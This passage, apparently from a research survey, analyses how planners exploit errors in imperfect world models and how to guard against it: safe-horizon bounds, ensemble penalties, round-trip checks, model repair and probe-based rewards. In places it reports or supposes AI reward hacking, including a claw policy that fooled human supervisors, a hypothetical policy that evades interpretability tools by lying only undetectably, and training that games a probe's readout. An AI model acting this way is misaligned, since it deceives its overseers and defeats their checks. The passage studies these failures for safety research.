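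However the robot moves between the rooms, using the right tools earns the most reward, using the wrong tools earns none, and vacuuming everywhere falls in between. Every possible model ranks the three policies the same way, so none has the different but harmless ranking that the guarantee would require. Exploitation is also impossible, so the counterexample disproves the guarantee but doesn't show that small policy sets are dangerous. It is still unknown which tasks and finite policy sets would allow such a guarantee.

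### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The paper also defines a weaker condition, because small reversals may not matter. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders and the gap in value between the policies is more than $\varepsilon$ under each model. For plans A and B, the true gap is 8 and the predicted gap is 6 in the opposite direction, so the models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable for any $\varepsilon$ below 6.

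This version allows a guarantee. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the greatest difference in the probability that the two models give to any set of next states. The effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter to the agent. The models cannot be $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any policy set if $h$ is no greater than

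$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

The formula comes from a limit on how wrong a predicted return can be. For any policy, the error is at most

$$h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

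which is $11 - 10 = 1$ in this example. If two models disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction, the predicted return of at least one policy must be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Keeping the error within $\varepsilon$ therefore rules out such a disagreement.

The limit can be reached, as in the following example. A robot can polish the floor of a landing by a safe method or a risky one, and both earn 1 per step. At each step, the risky method has a 1% chance of sending the robot down the stairs, after which it earns nothing. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the expected return is 11 for the safe method and 10 for the risky one. A model that swaps the two methods' outcomes has $\delta = 0.01$ and rates the risky method higher by exactly 1.

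Long horizons require very accurate models. The cleaning robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ has an effective horizon of 100 steps, so the same tolerance would require $\delta$ to be about 0.0001. The model must be this accurate for every state and action, including ones the robot would never encounter. An engineer would need to know the true probabilities to check this. The theorem also covers only finite environments that the agent observes fully.

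A model that fails the condition may still do little harm, and the size of its error alone is a poor guide to how much it does. The paper compared several models of a three-state environment, considering only policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state. A model with $\delta = 0.81$ reversed rankings by at most 0.66, but one with $\delta = 0.64$ reversed them by up to 4.35. The formula allowed reversals of more than 8 in both cases. A third model, with $\delta = 0.14$, reversed no rankings.

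### When a longer search finds worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation in released world models used to plan from images. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image, compared in the model's latent features. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and uses them to guide the next round. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach its goal.

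The researchers executed the planner's current plan after every round of search. With a world model called DINO-WM, the plan solved 56% of 148 Wall problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost, which applies the same cost function to the image each plan actually produced, rose after round 11. Since the objective had not changed, the planner was selecting plans that scored well because of the model's prediction errors.

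The effect appeared in seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Their final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems an earlier round had solved. In the other six, the final plans failed on at most 8% of such problems.

These failures are hard to detect from the model's predictions. For plans on problems that the planner had already solved, the predicted cost distinguished failures from successes barely better than chance. Measures of how unusual the predicted states were did little better, because the planner had chosen actions whose predicted results looked like a normal arrival at the goal. This weakens one of the main advantages of a world model for forecasting, since an engineer who ran a failing plan through the model would see the agent reach its goal.

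Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates and still had a normal error on held-out data. The planner then found actions that were too large, but the model predicted they would end in the right place.

Other planners show less sign of the problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for several planners. With a planning horizon of 10 steps, all of them overestimated the return by 2.05 to 2.19. The paper attributes these overestimates to how it trained its value estimate, and found no evidence that combining a gradient-based planner with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences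 between predicted and actual returns on one task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept them small.

### Penalising disagreement between models

The standard defence is to train several models on the same data and distrust plans about which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the adjusted reward as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$$

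where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO, a method from 2020, uses disagreement between models for $u$. MOReL, from the same year, instead ends an imagined sequence of actions when uncertainty becomes too high. Researchers developed both for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out.

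Suppose five models put B's chance of success at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 39%, while all five put A's at 90%. B's average predicted score is still 15, but the five predicted scores have a standard deviation of 13.6. Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers B's score to 8.2, so the agent chooses A. If all five models had put B's chance at 15%, the penalty would have been zero. Models trained on the same wrong labels can easily share an error in this way.

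On Wall, Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble penalty with several alternatives, including their own, which they call a round-trip check. A small extra network looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers the total of the five actions between them. If this total differs from the planned one, the plan receives a penalty. The table shows how many problems the final plan solved when the agent could not replan:

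| Method | Wall problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard search | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Standard search, with the model retrained on corrected labels | 82% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It suits tasks in which the effects of successive actions add up. With a jointed arm, it raised success only from 37% to 41%. It did not significantly help the six planners that had rarely lost a solution, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. The researchers therefore recommend executing a planner's intermediate plans on about 50 problems before adding the check, to find out whether the planner needs it. This test requires a simulator or a real environment in which failures are acceptable.

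Replanning also helped a lot. The usual Wall procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again. Under this procedure, the success rate after the second plan was 88% without the check and 89% with it.

Penalties for uncertainty also rule out good plans. If B did succeed 15% of the time, the penalised agent would still choose A. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time. The paper's own agent has no penalty and learns to try the second machine briefly before settling on the better one. Such a trial does little harm with slot machines, but an agent that tested lava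 in the same way might not survive.

The full method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory on imagined experience from 100 models. Each imagined sequence uses a single model, so the policy learns to infer from experience which model fits its surroundings. On twelve simulated movement data sets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 points, compared with 70.3 for MOPO and 83.6 for the best of the cautious methods. It did worst with narrow data. On a set of maze tasks, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best cautious method that used a world model.

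The right strength for a penalty added to NEUBAY depends on the data. A mild penalty left the average movement score almost unchanged at 80.4, but the strongest reduced it to 57.4. On one data set, however, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned some of NEUBAY's other settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice in this research but impossible for a developer who has only recorded data.

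### Two ways to shorten the horizon

The safe-horizon theorem suggests using a lower discount factor when the model is poor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015 for agents with little data. However, a lower discount factor makes the agent neglect later consequences. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a reward 20 steps away keeps 15% of its value, and damage that appears after 50 steps counts for less than 1%.

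Many systems shorten the imagined sequence instead and keep the discount factor. They imagine $H$ steps, then use a learned value estimate $Q$ for everything after that:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q$$

Shortening the planning horizon leaves fewer steps at which the model can be wrong, but it gives more weight to the value estimate $Q$ at the end of the plan, which may also be too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200.

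Ni and colleagues found that without an uncertainty penalty, short imagined sequences led to severe overestimates. A short sequence is therefore safe only if the estimate at its end is reliable. NEUBAY normally continues a sequence until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, which often takes 64 to 512 steps. Lowering this threshold to end sequences sooner reduced the average score on the movement tasks from 80.1 to as little as 22.5.

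### Repairing the model

Penalties and short horizons don't correct the model's errors. If a cautious agent also collects the data for further training, it may never visit the regions where its model is wrong. To address this in agents that learn by imitating an expert, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a cautious main policy and a separate explorer in *Beyond Conservatism*. The explorer seeks states where the models disagree, but where the main policy should still be able to return to expert-like behaviour. It controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full training episode. After training, they use only the main policy.

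The method raised success in one maze from 41% to 100% and the average return in a walking task from 421 to 594, compared with a cautious method that had no explorer. Success at pressing a handle fell from 75% to 70%. Chen and colleagues used only three training runs per task. The method also requires extra computation and sends the agent into states that its model predicts poorly, while relying on the same model to predict that the agent can recover from them.

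Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also worked on the exploitation theorems, propose in *RENEW* (2026) to correct the model with human judgements instead. People can usually tell that a robot passing through a wall is unrealistic, even if they could not operate the robot themselves. An annotator would compare two short sequences and choose the more physically realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because an annotator who was asked which sequence is better at the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

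The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, but replaces the reward with the log-probability that the world model gives to a sequence $\sigma$:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Training on the choices makes realistic transitions more probable under the model. Each choice carries little information, and a model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and concentrates its questions on states where an ensemble disagrees. The table shows how many transitions the model predicted correctly in mazes, before and after 1,600 comparisons:

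| Maze size | Before | Questions about random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, random questions made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. Results were less consistent in two control tasks with continuous states. Random questions worked better in one setting, and RENEW performed better in another that allowed fewer training steps. Disagreement among the models is a noisier sign of error in such tasks, and in any task it misses errors that all the models share.

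In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions made the comparisons in place of people, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues have yet to show that the method works with human mistakes. They measured prediction errors and uncertainty, but not whether a planner that used the repaired model earned more reward. The safe-horizon formula depends on the model's worst error anywhere, so high average accuracy does not guarantee a long horizon. If the model is confidently wrong about even one transition in a maze, $\delta$ is close to 1, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the guaranteed horizon is about two steps.

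## Tests of whether a world model makes goals more predictable

A direct test of model-based objectives would use two cleaning robots with identical training data, world models and planners. One would score camera images, and the other would score a latent variable for dirt in the room. People who knew how both robots worked would predict what each would do in unfamiliar buildings, and the experimenters would check those predictions. There appears to be no controlled experiment of this kind. The available evidence comes from theorems about which agents must have world models, and from experiments that change an agent's goal, its model or its way of choosing plans.

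There is at least one real example of the camera-based objective in this comparison. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead placed the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp, and its supervisors rewarded it. The fault was in the objective, which gave a high value to a situation nobody had foreseen. We can't tell from this example whether a model-based objective would have prevented this, because there was no second agent that scored the ball's estimated position.

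### Extracting a world model from a policy

The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that highly capable agents without a world model may not exist, so there may be none to compare with agents that have one. The theorem requires that the environment be finite and have fixed rules, and that the agent observe it fully, have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

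The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between sequences. The depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state and $\hat P$ is the estimate extracted from the policy, then

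$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. As a made-up example, suppose an engineer wants to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. Both goals require the robot to push the door ten times from the same spot. For one goal, the robot must first turn left, and the door must then open at most $k$ times. For the other, it must first turn right, and the door must open more than $k$ times. The robot's first turn shows which goal it is pursuing. If the door really opens 70% of the time, the chances are as follows:

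| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k = 7$. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from $k$ and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be from 0.55 to 0.75. More pushes narrow this range. The engineer only needs to see which way the robot first turns for each goal, so the robot never has to push the door.

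The extracted model can still miss rare events. With 50 pushes (a depth of 101) and a failure rate of 0.2, the error bound for this door is about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so the model could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on failure rates.

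These agents already planned with an explicit learned model. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that extraction can work from behaviour alone. It does not show that model-free training produces a similar model, and that claim rests on the theorem. Even this small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome to query, and Richens and colleagues call for more scalable methods.

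The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To open a door in one step, a robot has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

The theorem makes the contrast between model-based and model-free systems less clear for agents with longer goals, because both kinds may have world models and differ only in how they use them. But it does not imply that either kind of agent's goal refers to its world model. The goals in the proof are specified externally, and Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The CoinRun agents learned a single task, so the theorem does not cover them.

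Two of the assumptions matter particularly for the cleaning robot. One is that the agent sees its whole environment. If it sees only part, it is unclear what it has to learn about latent variables, such as the state of a room while the camera lens is covered. The other is that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents such as breaking the only camera.

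### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

The extraction procedure depends on knowing the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the policy and a known model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that if both the model and the goal are unknown, the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal.

Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction. It may want to clean the kitchen and believe the kitchen is on the left, or it may want to clean the lounge and believe the lounge is on the left. More observations at the same junction cannot distinguish these explanations, but they lead to different predictions once the robot sees a floor plan. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about the goal that does not come from the extracted model.

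We can learn more about an agent by changing its environment than by watching it in one place. Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. An agent that kept the room warm despite such changes would need to know what causes what.

Richens and Everitt proved a version of this claim in 2024. In Levine's illustration, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets the chance $\alpha$ that treatment A is the one that works. Let $a$ be A's cure rate when it works and $b$ be B's. If the agent switches to A at $\alpha = 0.3$, it must believe that

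$$0.3a = 0.7b$$

Its choice therefore shows that it treats A, where it works, as more than twice as effective as B. By repeating this with many changes to the environment, the experimenter can recover an approximate causal model, provided the agent responds well to all of them. The experimenter again has to know the agent's goal, which here is to cure the patient. The theorem also requires that the agent is told which change is in force and that its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score.

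Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment. For example, a robot might know that an open door and muddy footprints occur together without knowing which causes which. That can be enough for planning until someone props the door open for another reason. Success at many goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent will remain competent after a distribution shift, and no evidence that its goal will stay the same.

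### How a better model can serve a wrong goal

A more accurate world model helps an agent carry out its plans, whether or not the plans are good. Ngo and colleagues therefore warn that a better transition model could worsen goal misgeneralisation in an agent with a biased reward model.

The desk-scrubbing robot can illustrate the argument with made-up numbers. In the canteen, there is mud by the door and none under the tables. Suppose an inaccurate transition model sends the robot to the wrong one of these two places half the time, and the robot cleans wherever it ends up. The table gives the chance that it cleans the mud:

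| Reward model | Inaccurate transition model | Accurate transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Favours dirty places | 50% | 100% |
| Favours the floor under tables | 50% | 0% |

The better model doubles the success rate of the robot with the right goal and reduces the other robot's to zero. It also makes both robots more consistent. Someone who knew that the second robot favoured tables could now predict its destination every time, but someone who assumed it sought dirt would always be wrong. A more accurate world model can therefore make behaviour easier to predict for someone who knows the goal, without revealing what the goal is.

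Ngo and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that measures which usually improve generalisation may be ineffective or harmful when an agent has the wrong goal. The argument applies equally to model-based objectives if engineers have chosen the wrong latent variable.

They also consider it unclear which representations the planner PlaNet learned. Its reward model would count as an internally represented goal if it had learned robust representations of desirable outcomes. There is better evidence for AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, because researchers found many human chess concepts in its network, including king safety. This shows that a planner can learn meaningful variables, but chess has a fixed winning condition and does not test whether a goal stays the same when the environment changes.

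### Rejecting impossible subgoals

Some planning agents use a network to generate future states as subgoals, but the agent cannot always reach these states. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, trained a second network, an evaluator, to reject the unreachable ones. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the experiments in more detail. The experiments test the harm from errors in an agent's predictions, because the agent is rewarded for the same things with or without the evaluator.

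In the main environment, an agent crosses a grid with patches of lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then defeats a monster. The agent cannot drop either item. The generator sometimes proposes an impossible state, such as a map with no agent on it. It can also propose a possible state that has become unreachable, such as one without the sword after the agent has picked it up. For an agent called Skipper, about 3% of proposals were impossible and about 5% were possible but unreachable.

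Even these low rates can affect many plans, because Skipper evaluates several proposed states at once. If each state has an independent 8% chance of being infeasible, a set of 12 will contain at least one infeasible state 63% of the time, and a route through that state may look like a shortcut.

The evaluator estimates $D(s,g)$, the number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the evaluator updates its estimate by the rule

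$$D(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s',g)$$

The distance is 0 if the agent has reached the target and infinite if the episode ends first. No state has distance 0 from an impossible target, so repeated updates raise the estimate until it reaches the evaluator's maximum. In the experiments that maximum was 16 steps, so a reachable target 20 steps away would get much the same estimate as an impossible one.

An evaluator trained only on states the agent had reached would learn nothing about impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of its training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's proposals. The evaluator estimates a distribution over distances, so it also works for agents that imagine only one step ahead. If it assigns a low probability to a distance of one, the imagined next state is probably wrong.

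The researchers trained each agent on 50 maps, then tested it on new maps with less or more lava, where it started far from the monster and without either item. Over 20 training runs, the evaluator reduced how often Skipper chose impossible subgoals and improved its performance on the new maps. LEAP, which plans a whole sequence of subgoals, also improved. One impossible subgoal can ruin its whole plan, and LEAP failed so often on 12 × 12 maps that Zhao reports its results on 8 × 8 maps. LEAP gained more in a second environment, where real states never become unreachable.

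These results support checking a world model's proposals before acting on them. Zhao argues that the check also reduces goal misgeneralisation by making the agent less likely to pursue a problematic target. This is reasonable for intermediate targets, but the evaluator estimates only whether the agent can reach a state, not whether anyone wants it to. The end of a CoinRun level was reachable, so it would have passed a feasibility check.

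Visible subgoals could also help a forecaster, because the targets in these experiments resemble observations and an engineer could look at the next one before the agent moved. The experiments measured how often agents chose infeasible targets and how well they performed, but not whether people could predict their behaviour.

Another of Zhao's comparisons suggests that subgoals mainly help an agent learn faster. A version of Skipper that always headed straight for the final goal improved more slowly but later caught up. All these results come from small grids. Zhao also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, which learns a latent world model, but lacked the computing power to obtain results.

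### Giving an agent a new goal

An agent that plans with a world model can accept a new goal without retraining, because the planner can use the same predictions to evaluate different outcomes. The extraction experiment by Richens and colleagues also tests this ability. Their agents learned from random movement, with no particular goal, and then had to plan for many goals. Agents with more experience could achieve longer goals on average, but they still failed completely at some goals.

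A small prediction error can cause such a failure. Suppose an agent can choose to aim for 50 successes in a row or 55 failures in a row, and each attempt really succeeds half the time. The 50 successes are 32 times as likely. An agent that estimates the chance of success at 0.47 instead of 0.5 will consider the 55 failures more likely and choose them. Its chance of achieving the goal is then about 3% of the best possible chance, although both outcomes were very unlikely. The goal was correct, and the failure came entirely from the model.

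Random movement also gave the agents experience that did not depend on any one goal. By contrast, a robot that has only cleaned offices may have a poor model of watering plants, so a new reward for healthy plants would send it into situations that it predicts badly. The new goal can also be external. An engineer could replace "no dirt in the image" with "green leaves in the image", and the robot might satisfy it by holding up a picture of a plant. Being able to change the goal helps with correcting an agent, but it does not make the new goal work better in unfamiliar situations.

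In 2023, Mini and colleagues redirected their maze agent by editing its internal activity instead of its reward. This tests what the policy has learned to pursue. It also gives a forecaster more information than behaviour alone, because the location of the edit predicts which way the agent moves.

However, the edit may have changed a belief instead of a goal. If the activation represents where the cheese is, changing it is like deceiving an agent that still wants cheese. Changing the agent's goal would mean making it seek the corner, for example, or avoid cheese. The edit is also a form of activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs and which Levine describes as often brittle and unreliable.

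### Rewards read from a model's own activations

For a language model, a model-based objective could be a reward that a probe reads from the model's internal activity. For example, developers might reward answers that the model represents as true. Byrnes's proposal for rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts would also need this kind of readout. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, whereas here the reward itself would depend on the model's beliefs.

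Any such probe makes errors, and training can increase them. Let $z$ be the internal activity of the network being trained and $w$ the fixed weights of the probe, so that the reward is $w \cdot z$. With an ordinary reward model, the network can gain reward by giving answers that the reward model scores too highly. When the probe reads the network being trained, the network can also gain reward by changing $z$ without changing its answers.

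Suppose $z$ has two parts. The probe reads only the first, and the model uses only the second to choose its answer. Training could change $z$ from $(-1, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$, which would raise the probe's score from −1 to 1 without changing the model's false answer. The objective would then give that answer the wrong value, even though the probe was accurate before training.

Developers could prevent this by applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model, since a readout from the live model can lose its meaning during training. But the copy would be a classifier separate from the agent's current world model, which makes the objective external. The policy could still find answers that the copy misjudges, and the copy would not learn about new situations that the trained model encounters.

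A capable model might also exploit the readout knowingly. Ngo and colleagues give a hypothetical example of reward hacking in which a policy works out which lies existing interpretability tools could catch, then gives only answers that those tools cannot show to be false. A probe can also be highly accurate before training and still not track the truth. Jayabahu's ally-only probe failed in the rival rounds although nobody had trained the model to evade it.

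To find out whether a readout stays accurate under optimisation, researchers would have to compare the probe's score with the truth throughout training, as Gao and colleagues compared proxy and gold rewards. Jayabahu's game would allow this, because the tester knows the secret bit in every round. The comparison is much harder for questions that people cannot answer themselves, and developers would most want such a reward for those questions.
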